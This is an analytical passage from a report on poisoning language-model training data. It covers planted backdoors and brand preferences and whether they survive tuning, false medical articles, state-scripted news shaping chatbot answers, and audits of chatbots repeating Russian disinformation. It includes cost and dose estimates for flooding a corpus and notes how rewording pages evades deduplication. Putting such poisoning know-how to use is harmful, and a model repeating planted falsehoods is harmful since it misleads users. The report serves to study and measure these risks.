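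Two of the team's other tests suggest that text opposing the planted habit weakens it much more than ordinary text does. In one, the researchers gave the poisoned Pythia model at least 1,700 further updates on ordinary text, or about 1.7 million samples, and the backdoor weakened only slowly. In the other, they trained it on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the reverse of the planted habit, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. The two tests used different training methods, so the comparison is rough.

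Developers can't write such examples for a trigger they don't know about. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived post-training, presumably because none of the examples addressed it. Souly and colleagues did not post-train the models in which they planted a backdoor with 250 documents, so it is unknown whether that backdoor would also survive.

### Preferences between well-known companies

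Graf and colleagues planted opinions with no trigger. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna, for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. For each experiment, they repeated 40 of these texts about one pair until the texts made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, then tuned them on chat and safety examples that contained no planted text.

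The team measured the effect with 20 other questions about each pair of companies. Each question had two answers, identical except that the names were swapped. The score was how often the model gave the higher probability to the answer favouring the planted company. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows the change in percentage points from a clean model of the same size, averaged over the three pairs, before and after instruction tuning.

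| Parameters | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0, then +1.8 | +9.5, then +5.5 | +18.6, then +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7, then +3.1 | +16.0, then +5.3 | +20.1, then +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5, then +4.2 | +15.1, then +2.9 | +19.6, then +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1, then +1.5 | +17.6, then +2.7 | +20.7, then +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2, then +2.3 | +18.7, then +3.3 | +19.0, then +2.6 |

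Before tuning, planted text clearly affected models of every size. Even the lowest dose moved the largest model by 11 points. The effect then levelled off at about 20 points, so raising the dose from 0.01% to 0.1% barely increased it for the largest model.

The highest dose for that model was 0.1% of a corpus of about 52 billion tokens, or 52 million tokens. At roughly 50 tokens per text, that is about a million texts, or 26,000 copies of each of the 40. If a campaigner published those copies as separate pages, exact deduplication would reduce them to 40. It would not remove comments scattered over other people's pages, but the campaigner would still have to get a million of them into the corpus.

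After tuning, the largest model kept 2.6 of its 19 points, while the smallest kept 7.4 of 18.6. In the largest model, the three doses left between 2.3 and 3.3 points, so a hundredfold increase in planted text made no visible difference after tuning. Changes this small may be mostly noise, since each pair of companies had only 20 test questions and the results don't fall steadily with model size. The 709-million-parameter model kept less than the 1.3-billion-parameter one.

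The score is also weak evidence of what a user would read, because it compares the probabilities of two prepared answers. A model that gives the sentence about Boeing a slightly higher probability might still answer an open question with the statement that both companies make good aircraft.

### Why tuning removes so much

Post-training removes some planted behavior by training the model directly against it. Zhang and colleagues planted harmful answers, then used safety training to teach the model to give safe ones. After this training, the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean models, though the trigger often made their text incoherent.

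The loss of the brand preferences is harder to explain, because the tuning examples presumably contained very little about Boeing or Citroen. The form of the planted text may be part of the explanation. Graf and colleagues tried three forms: one labelled the speakers as user and assistant, one marked the question and the answer with single letters, and one had no labels. In the largest model at the highest dose, all three had nearly the same effect before tuning.

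| Form of the planted text | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| User and assistant labels | +19.0 | +2.6 |
| Question and answer labels | +19.3 | +2.2 |
| No labels | +18.2 | −0.3 |

The team tested each untuned model with prompts in the same format as its planted text, and each tuned model with chat prompts. The largest model may have learned that texts in the planted format favour Boeing, without applying this to conversations. If so, tuning hid the preference without erasing it, and a prompt in the original format might bring it back. Testing the tuned models with such prompts would help settle this.

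The unlabelled result is probably the most relevant to a campaign, because a copied news article looks even less like a chat than an unlabelled question and answer do. The Hanover Institute's articles are closer to the forms that still had some effect, since many of them have a question that a user is likely to ask as the title.

Large commercial models may still keep some of what is planted. The proportion that survived tuning at the highest dose fell from about 40% in the smallest model to less than 15% in the two largest, and if that trend continued, almost nothing would survive at commercial scale. But Souly and colleagues cite earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues in which larger models kept backdoors better, although Hubinger's team planted them by fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues also used only one stage of post-training, less than a commercial model gets.

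Zhang and colleagues found planted beliefs after two stages of training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used 100 comparisons, half between competing products and half between facts. For the facts, they always planted the wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and invented an area for each.

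This is better evidence than the brand preferences that planted text can make a model accept a claim that honest text contradicts. But the dose was again very high. If the researchers divided the planted tokens evenly among the 100 comparisons, each got about a million. A corpus of 100 billion tokens probably contains far less than that on whether Texas is larger than California. There would then have been more planted text than honest text on the question, so the result doesn't show how well a campaign would work if its text were a small minority.

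In this experiment, the team used chats both to plant all the beliefs and to test for them. This favours the attacker and may be one reason the beliefs survived better than in the later study.

### False medical articles

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of planted articles, the form of text most campaigns publish. They had a language model write 50,000 false medical articles, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens and models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion. In one set of experiments, false articles on general medicine, medications or neurosurgery made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text.

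The researchers also tried far smaller amounts of planted text. According to the study's abstract, replacing 0.001% of the training tokens was enough to make a model more likely to repeat medical errors. In the larger corpus, that is about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 articles of average length, which would have cost less than $4 at the same price.

To measure harm, the researchers had the models continue the beginning of a text, such as the name of a vaccine followed by "may cause". People then judged whether the completion could hurt a patient. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. If that means percentage points, about one more completion in twenty was harmful. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reported that this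 amount of planted text makes "the entire training set" likely to spread errors, which greatly overstates the result.

The Pile, the collection of texts that the team poisoned, includes a large body of medical research, which supplies most of its mentions of medical concepts. The study is therefore the best sign among these experiments that ordinary-looking articles, even in small amounts, can affect what a model learns about a subject with plenty of honest text.

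Still, the articles contained many different falsehoods, and the reviewers counted harmful statements of any kind. The increase in medical mistakes therefore doesn't show that a model would repeat a particular claim, which is what a campaigner wants. The researchers tested text completion, and a chatbot answering a patient's question might behave differently.

Kunst and colleagues nevertheless apply the result to politics, suggesting that a sustained campaign on one political subject could introduce "durable biases" into later models. They also cite work by Bowen and colleagues, in which fine-tuning a model on 5,000 examples introduced harmful behaviours when 25 to 100 of them were planted. But a campaigner who publishes web pages can't write a developer's fine-tuning examples, and a share of 0.5% to 2% is far more than any campaign could expect in a pretraining corpus. The experiments by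 Graf and colleagues also give reason to doubt that such biases would last. Other researchers have trained a model further on Chinese state media, which is closer to real propaganda than any of these planted texts.

### The same number at a tenth of the share

Souly and colleagues showed that the number of planted documents determines whether a model learns a trigger, but the best evidence about beliefs is indirect. Graf and colleagues trained larger models on more text, so some of their models were trained on almost the same number of planted tokens even though the planted share of the text differed tenfold. The table pairs those models and shows the changes measured before and after tuning.

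| Planted tokens | Smaller model, larger share | Larger model, a tenth of the share |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | 65 million at 0.01%: +9.5, then +5.5 | 709 million at 0.001%: +11.1, then +1.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 million | 150 million at 0.01%: +16.0, then +5.3 | 1.3 billion at 0.001%: +11.2, then +2.3 |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 65 million at 0.1%: +18.6, then +7.4 | 709 million at 0.01%: +17.6, then +2.7 |
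| 5 to 6 million | 150 million at 0.1%: +20.1, then +5.6 | 1.3 billion at 0.01%: +18.7, then +3.3 |

Before tuning, the models in each row differ by 1 to 5 points. Models with the same share of planted tokens but different numbers of them differ more. At a share of 0.001%, for example, the effect grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which was trained on twenty times as many planted tokens. The number of planted tokens therefore predicts the effect better than their share does, even though the larger corpora presumably also contained more honest text about the same companies.

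This is not settled, for two reasons. The bottom two rows are close to the 20-point ceiling, where neither number nor share makes much difference. Model size also changes along with corpus size in every row, and larger models might learn more from each text, which could make up for the smaller share. Training models of one size on corpora of different sizes would separate the effects of model size and corpus size. Souly and colleagues did this for the trigger with some of their smaller models.

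After tuning, the larger model kept less of the effect in all four rows. This may be because the smaller share of planted text left its preference weaker in a way the first test missed, or because tuning works better on larger models. The data fit either explanation.

The estimate for a real campaign depends greatly on whether the amount of planted text matters or its share of the corpus. At 1,000 tokens a page, the 500 or so English Pravda pages that might pass filters like those of Olmo 3 contain half a million tokens. That is about the lowest dose that Graf and colleagues gave their largest model, and it moved the model 11 points before tuning and 2 after. In a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, though, the same pages would have only a fortieth of the share they would have had in that experiment. The pages also cover a great many stories, so even if only the amount matters, any one claim would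 get only a small part of the dose.

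## State-controlled media: the largest observed case

A government that tells its newspapers what to print can plant far more pages than the 500 or so from Pravda that might survive filtering. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that such control already affects commercial chatbots. Their evidence comes from six studies, each covering part of the process by which newspaper text influences a chatbot's answers.

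Five of the studies are about China. The team began with 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that some of its members had previously traced to central government scripts. It added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. The researchers call both sets of articles state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected, whether or not it appears on a government site.

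### Official wording on ordinary websites

The first study looked for this text in CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl with about 189 million documents in Chinese. The researchers split every document into runs of five words. If one document has A different runs, another has B, and they share S, then their similarity is

S/√(AB),

provided that no run occurs twice in a document. The team counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match, so two documents with 500 runs each would need 100 in common. By this measure 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched a state-coordinated article.

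Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs by hand. Even among pairs scoring just above the cutoff, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying, either between the two texts or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did. Most matches were partial. Many were pages with several unrelated items, only some of which overlapped with the article, and some shared little more than the stock phrases of Chinese officials. The 3.1 million figure is therefore a count of pages that contain official wording.

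The matches were concentrated in pages about politics. Between 3.28% and 23.98% of pages that mentioned particular leaders or institutions matched, depending on the keyword, while pages about soccer or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news domain, compared with 7.6% of all the Chinese documents. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's and a machine manufacturer's. The team's list of domains was probably incomplete, but a developer who blocked every site on it would still keep most of the official wording. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes the same phrasing moving "through newspapers, apps, reposts, and ordinary webpages."

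Princeton SPIA also repeats the finding that state-coordinated text was 41 times as common as Chinese-language Wikipedia. For that ratio, the team counted pages on any site that shared the state's wording, but counted only pages on Wikipedia's own domain for Wikipedia. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as the state's, the ratio was about 12.

### Phrases that commercial models complete

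The team tested whether commercial models had trained on such text by having them complete phrases, as DFRLab did with Llama. It chose the 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese pages, then gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each. The models produced a nearly identical second half for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

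The team estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the others, which is evidence against the explanation that political slogans are just easy to guess. Still, some of the state phrases were formulas such as "Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era", which a model could have learned from almost any official page.

A harder test used three-sentence passages from 6,499 scripted articles, each based on a script that at least 30 newspapers had printed on one day. Together the five models completed 37 different passages. Four could finish a report of Xi's condolences to Vladimir Putin after a fire on a passenger jet in Moscow. But that report ends almost the same way as his message to Lebanon after the Beirut port explosion, which two of them also completed, so they may have learned the wording from other messages. The tests are strong evidence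 that these models trained on a great deal of official Chinese wording, and weaker evidence that they trained on particular scripted articles.

### Further training on scripted news

In the third study, Waight and colleagues measured the effect of the text by adding it to a model themselves. They chose Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, and gave separate copies further pretraining on one of three sets of documents:

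- newspaper articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, similar in subject, year and length
- ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length from CulturaX, without the state-coordinated ones

They then tuned every copy on the same English instructions and asked each one, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a copy that had only been tuned. The copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time.

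The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, though less so. Part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general and part from news about the same events, but scripting adds to both. After 64,000 documents, the copies answered differently when asked whether China is an autocracy. The copy trained on ordinary web pages answered yes, as did the original model. The copy trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the copy trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

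The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. A model whose answers all became slightly more favourable would score 100%. The added text was also unlike anything in a real corpus. It consisted entirely of scripted news and came at the end of pretraining, when new text tends to have most influence. That may be why the effect survived tuning so much better than Graf's planted brand preferences did. The team accepts that the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism, since nobody outside the companies knows how closely it resembles commercial training.

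Training on scripted Chinese articles also changed the answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and weaker in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. If commercial models learned from similar text, their answers should therefore be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

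The fourth study tested this by putting 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, in both languages. The team then translated the answers so that nine human raters could not tell which language each had come from. On average, 75.3% of the raters found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China. For 191 questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

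A larger test, with language models as judges, gave similar results for questions about China.

| Model | Answer to the Chinese prompt judged more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The difference was larger in each company's bigger model. This is a reason to doubt the extrapolation from Graf's small models that learned preferences fade away at commercial scale.

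In the fifth study, the team repeated the test with 952 questions mentioning Xi or the Communist Party that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers in Chinese were again more favourable. Half of the Chinese political requests in a sample from ChatGPT asked for help writing something for school or work, so the slant can reach readers who never used the chatbot.

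The main rival explanation is that people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, without any government script. The questions about other subjects rule out a general tendency to be positive in Chinese, but they can't rule out patriotism. In the training experiment, however, scripted news had more effect than ordinary Chinese pages. Several commercial models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, with no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Patriotism alone wouldn't explain the answers about Russia and North Korea, though people who have heard their government's view of neighbouring countries for years might well share it.

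Post-training could also contribute, because developers may have used mostly English examples to train their models to discuss authoritarian governments critically. Comparing answers in two languages can't separate this effect from the influence of Chinese news.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the sixth study, the team looked for the same pattern in 37 countries other than China. Each is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, a threshold chosen because a government can dominate the text in a language that few people use abroad. Four models answered about 134 questions on each country, its leaders and its institutions, once in English and once in the national language.

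The less free a country's press was, the more favourable the models' answers were in its own language compared with English. For countries with the freest press, the Claude models showed almost no difference between the languages, and the GPT models were somewhat harsher in the national language. The researchers suggest that competing news media produce more negative news. If so, part of the pattern comes from criticism in the free press, and a government can shape a model by suppressing criticism as well as by publishing praise.

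The pattern did not appear when the team asked about China or the United States in the same languages. It mostly held when the team replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison, and when it used other measures of press freedom. But countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways, including wealth and how much their people publish online, and a correlation across 37 countries can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of press freedom.

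Waight and colleagues say that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media is the best explanation for all six results together. That seems right for the presence of the text and its ability to change a model. It is less certain how much of the difference in commercial models' answers the text explains, because nobody has trained a commercial model without it for comparison. The main audits used models from 2023 to early 2025, although the team reports repeating the completion test, the Chinese-English comparison and the 37-country study with the newest models available at publication.

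### When independent publishers leave

WorldStateMedia, an October 2026 dataset, covers far more countries but includes only pages from the outlets' own sites. Li and colleagues built it for *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* by searching two filtered corpora, FineWeb for English and FineWeb-2 for other languages, where they found 118 million articles in 114 languages. They used ratings from the State Media Monitor database to separate outlets whose governments control the editing from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

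The share of English state-media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. It first jumped in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. The last jump came mainly after late 2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold and the number from controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute the fall in independent pages to publishers who had told web crawlers not to visit their sites.

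The totals show how much the departures matter. State media's share of English pages fell from 0.36% in the 2013 data to 0.19% in 2025. Combined with the size of the first and last crawls, these shares imply the following approximate counts.

| English state media pages in one crawl | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled outlets | 300,000 | 350,000 |
| Independent outlets | 470,000 | 21,000 |

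Controlled outlets have only slightly more pages per crawl than in 2013, but independent outlets have lost about 95% of theirs. Publishers have good reasons to block crawlers, such as protecting work they want AI companies to pay for. State-owned outlets need the money less and often have no paywall. Blocking reduces h in the formula for a campaign's share, m/(m + h), so the state's share grows without any extra effort.

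Part of the rise depends on how broadcasters are classified. The team applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 State Media Monitor reclassified the US government's broadcasters, including Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%. The figures also leave out private newspapers, so they don't measure how much total independent journalism remains in the corpus.

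State media's share of all English pages never rose much above 0.6%. In some smaller languages it is far larger.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | From state media | Of those, from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 85.1% |
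| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

A search by domain misses official wording that appears on other sites, which helps explain the low figure for Chinese. In CulturaX, 1.64% of Chinese pages carried official wording, but only 12% of those were on known government or news sites. Those make up about 0.2% of all Chinese pages, which matches the figure in the table. The match is partly luck, because the two corpora and lists of sites differ, but the shares in the table are probably well below the amount of state wording in each language.

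One side of a conflict can publish far more in English than the other. The researchers compared 215,984 English articles from state-controlled outlets in Russia with 4,066 from those in Ukraine. On most subjects related to Crimea, 95% to 99% of the factual claims they extracted came from the Russian articles. One of these claims was that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", whereas a Ukrainian article stated that Russia annexed it. A model's training data would also include British and American newspaper coverage of Crimea, if those newspapers still allow crawlers.

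### Retrieving a government's news

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of retrieval. They had four models from 2024 use retrieved state media articles to answer 720 questions about who owns 251 disputed territories. They asked each question in the languages of the countries that claim the territory. In one version, a question in Russian retrieved articles only from Russian outlets. In the other, it retrieved articles from the outlets of all the claimants.

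With a single country's media, the models' answers moved towards that country's claims. The team measured the resulting gap between languages as

(C − N)/N,

where C is how often the answer in the language of the country that controls the territory agrees with Wikipedia, and N is the average for the other claimants' languages. If C were 80% and N 40%, the gap would be 100%. It exceeded 100% for two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, when they read a country's English-language articles, which governments write for foreigners. Articles in the national language had less effect on average. Either the English articles are more partisan, or models trust English text more, and the experiment can't tell which.

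Mixing the claimants' media made every model more consistent across languages but did not make the answers more accurate. Agreement with Wikipedia was lowest with mixed sources. Across the tests with state media, agreement fell in 8 of 16 cases and rose in 2. Retrieving from Wikipedia itself raised agreement in 7 of 8 cases.

This experiment shows how models respond when given one government's news. A real search would usually return other sources too, so the single-country version resembles a search in a language where one state publishes most of the news.

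### What fake networks lack

Nearly all the scripted Chinese newspaper articles appeared before ChatGPT, so their writers can't have meant them for chatbots. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that the researchers suspect the articles' influence is a by-product of how companies train models, not a direct attempt at manipulation. This case is not LLM grooming under this report's definition, but it shows that text can affect a model through volume and repetition alone. A government that knows this could start to write with models in mind.

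The scripts also produce much the same problem as a Sybil attack, but without false identities. Dozens of real newspapers print one author's text, so a filter that checks whether each newspaper exists would approve them all. A private operator such as the Pravda network can register domains, but it can't order established newspapers to print its articles or censor anyone who disagrees, and few plumbers or biotech companies copy its phrases onto their own sites. As a result, one filtered corpus contains 3.1 million Chinese pages with official wording, compared with DFRLab's 40,000 English Pravda pages in all of Common Crawl.

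Articles from established outlets also appear more times in the corpus because their pages stay online. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article can enter the corpus again whenever the crawler returns. The 79 million English articles in WorldStateMedia come from 21 million web addresses, or nearly four copies per address on average. A site that loses its host after a few months, as the SDA's Armenian encyclopedias did, gets few repeat copies.

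Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence if it publishes a great deal, repeats the same phrasing, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. Repeating the same phrasing is difficult for a flooding campaign, because rewording each page to get past deduplication removes the fixed phrases that a model learns most easily. Official Chinese wording avoids this trade-off because it appears in millions of otherwise different pages.

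The third condition favors the campaigner, because flooding a small language takes little text. The Uyghur corpus contains only about 30,000 state media pages. A language model could write that many for about $500, at 1.7 cents each, and the Pravda network publishes that many articles in roughly three days. If the new pages got into the corpus, there would be very little honest text to outweigh them.

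## Audits of chatbots: how often planted claims come back

Audits in 2025 and 2026 found that chatbots repeated planted claims between 5% and 71% of the time. The audits tested products from the same few companies, so much of that spread probably comes from differences in the questions and scoring.

### One answer in three, or one in twenty

NewsGuard's figure of 33% comes from Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They chose 15 false claims that Pravda sites had carried between April 2022 and February 2025. According to UNITED24 Media, they tested each claim on ten chatbots with an "innocent", a "leading" and a "malign" prompt, producing 450 answers. AIN's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other chatbots spread Russian propaganda* (2025) lists the chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini, Claude and less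 popular systems such as Pi and You.com's assistant. Eight of the ten cited sources, and seven of those cited Pravda articles.

Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources* reports that the chatbots repeated the claim in 151 answers (33.55%), gave a non-response in 82 (18.22%) and debunked it in 217 (48.22%).

Less than seven weeks later, on 22 April 2025, a team from Manchester and Bern tried to check this result by putting 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*). Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three dealt with widely debunked claims, such as that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and five matched details that the team had found only in Pravda articles. The team asked each chatbot every question four times in each city, which gave 416 answers,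 and let the chatbots decide whether to search the web.

Of the answers, 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Of the other 30, ten presented the Pravda network's claims among conflicting reports, and only one warned that the site was known for disinformation.

### The same answers under other rules

Alyukov and colleagues accused NewsGuard of failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* gives some reason to doubt this. It notes that some answers NewsGuard scored as debunks cited the misleading sources, so a citation alone evidently didn't count as a failure.

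Even a very harsh rule about citations would not close the gap. Suppose that an answer in the Manchester and Bern data fails if it confirms the claim or cites a Pravda site for any reason, even to warn against it. The number of failures is then

21 + 34 − 4 = 51,

or 12% of the 416 answers. That is more than double the published 5%, but still far below 33%.

Non-responses make a bigger difference. NewsGuard ran a similar audit in June 2024. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* reports that, of 570 answers, 152 repeated the false claim, 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, 144 were refusals and 245 were debunks. The table shows both audits scored under three rules, assuming that the 151 answers from March 2025 include any with disclaimers.

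| What counts as a failure | June 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the claim, as a share of all answers | 32% | 34% |
| Repeating the claim, leaving out non-responses | 42% | 41% |
| Anything except a debunk | 57% | 52% |

Under the first rule the chatbots got slightly worse between the two audits, and under the others they got better. The choice of rule also affects how large the increase in false answers looks in NewsGuard's later work. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that ten chatbots repeated false news claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, about twice the rate of a year earlier. Over that year, refusals fell from 31% to zero as the companies added web search. If the 2024 rate was half of 35%, then the share of false answers, leaving out refusals, rose from about 25% to 35%, which is much less than a doubling.

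### Why both figures can be right

The two teams worded their questions very differently. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain questions, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and told the chatbot to begin with yes or no. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were leading or malign. According to a report relayed by flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a post on a personal blog, NewsGuard told the Swiss newspaper NZZ that it had written its prompts so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood.

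*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an ISD audit, tested how the wording of a question affects the sources chatbots cite. The audit used one neutral, one biased and one malicious question on each of five topics about the war in Ukraine. One neutral question was whether Ukraine was having trouble recruiting soldiers. In the malicious version, the user claimed to be a journalist and asked for examples of Ukraine grabbing men off the street. Chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones, with an average of 17.7%.

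If NewsGuard's results depended on wording to the same degree, the failure rate for its innocent prompts would have been about

33.6 × 11/17.7 ≈ 21%.

Neutral wording would then explain a drop from 34% to 21%, but not to 5%. This comparison is rough because ISD counted citations while NewsGuard counted repeated claims, and leading questions may affect repeated claims more than citations.

The choice of claims probably explains much of the remaining variation. NewsGuard's own results vary a good deal from one set of claims to another. In NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection*, the top ten chatbots produced disinformation in one in five responses about a different set of Russian claims. An audit of falsehoods about an Australian election gave a rate of 16.6%, according to flyingpenguin.

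The highest rates come from the most obscure subjects. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index chose topics because mainstream media had hardly covered them. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. The count includes claims that are merely contested, so some answers may not have been false.

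Luck in choosing claims could also explain part of the difference, because hundreds of answers about 15 claims aren't hundreds of independent tests. In the extreme case where all chatbots respond to a given claim in the same way, a rate of 33% would mean five bad claims out of 15, and a rate of 5% would mean at most one out of 13. If six bad claims were divided at random between sets of these sizes, the set of 13 would get at most one of them about 12% of the time. Real chatbots disagree more than this, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

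It is less likely that Alyukov and colleagues simply picked better chatbots. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, ChatGPT repeated false claims in 40% of answers, Copilot in 37% and Gemini in 17%. Gemini did about as badly in the Manchester and Bern test, where its 13.5% was the worst result of the four chatbots, while ChatGPT confirmed only 3 claims in 104 answers. These rankings may not mean much, because NewsGuard had only 30 answers per chatbot in August, from three prompts for each of ten claims, and Gemini's 17% was five answers.

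Differences between model versions add more uncertainty. When Alyukov and colleagues tested Grok-3 in Britain on seven of their questions, about 10% of its answers confirmed false claims, while Grok-2 had confirmed none there.

Finally, one audit can distort the results of the next. By April 2025, a chatbot searching for one of NewsGuard's published claims could find NewsGuard's own report calling it false. Companies also fix the failures that auditors show them, though not always thoroughly. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped directly quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, but in April it produced 28 of the 34 answers in which Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda links.

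This gives auditors a reason to keep prompts secret until a test is over, but not indefinitely. According to Alyukov and colleagues, NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its coding scheme. Without these, nobody else can rerun the 450 prompts on one set of models and measure how much of the gap comes from the wording and how much from the claims. For now, the 33% is best read as the rate at which ten chatbots went along with selected falsehoods, mostly when the prompts pushed them to, and the 5% as the rate at which four popular chatbots confirmed a partly different set of falsehoods when asked plainly. How often users see such answers also depends on how often they ask such questions, which only the companies know.

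### Counting sources instead of falsehoods

ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek its 15 questions in five languages and got 300 answers. Almost 18% cited a source that the researchers attributed to the Russian state, such as RT or a site linked to Russian intelligence. Language made little difference. Such sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each for Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each for French and German.

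Only two links in ISD's audit led to the Pravda network, while 8% of answers cited it in the Manchester and Bern test. ISD may have found fewer because it asked about broad subjects such as peace talks and refugees. Alyukov and colleagues got no Pravda links from their three general questions. All 34 links came from narrow questions, and they attribute this to data voids.

The result of a citation count depends heavily on which sources it counts. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reports "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of responses from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to about 180 questions on three conflicts. But the think tank's list of sources includes Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency, which many newspapers quote as ordinary news outlets. Its researchers also ended every prompt with an instruction to cite sources,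 which gave each chatbot more chances to name one on the list.

Auditors who check only domain names can also miss state media articles reposted on other sites. In Italian, Spanish and German, ChatGPT answered questions about Ukrainian war crimes with a link to azerbaycan.com, which had reposted an English article from RT. Maristany de las Casas caught the repost because analysts read the sources.

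### Audits from 2026

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published *GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine, 2026), an audit of claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned organisation that presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that the Demos team took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote prompts in English, German and French for five models. One claim was that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products.

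Of 3,000 answers, 16.6% supported the foundation's claims or treated them as a legitimate side of a debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims. The headline result of one in six counts only the first group. Under a stricter rule that requires a chatbot to warn users about the source or reject its claims, the failure rate would be 47.5%.

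OpenAI objected that the team had tested GPT-4.1 Mini, a retired model that was available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral distinguished its raw model from its finished product, which has built-in reasoning and checks context. These are fair objections to applying the 16.6% to what ordinary users see. But many other companies build products on such raw models, and their users may get answers similar to those in the audit.

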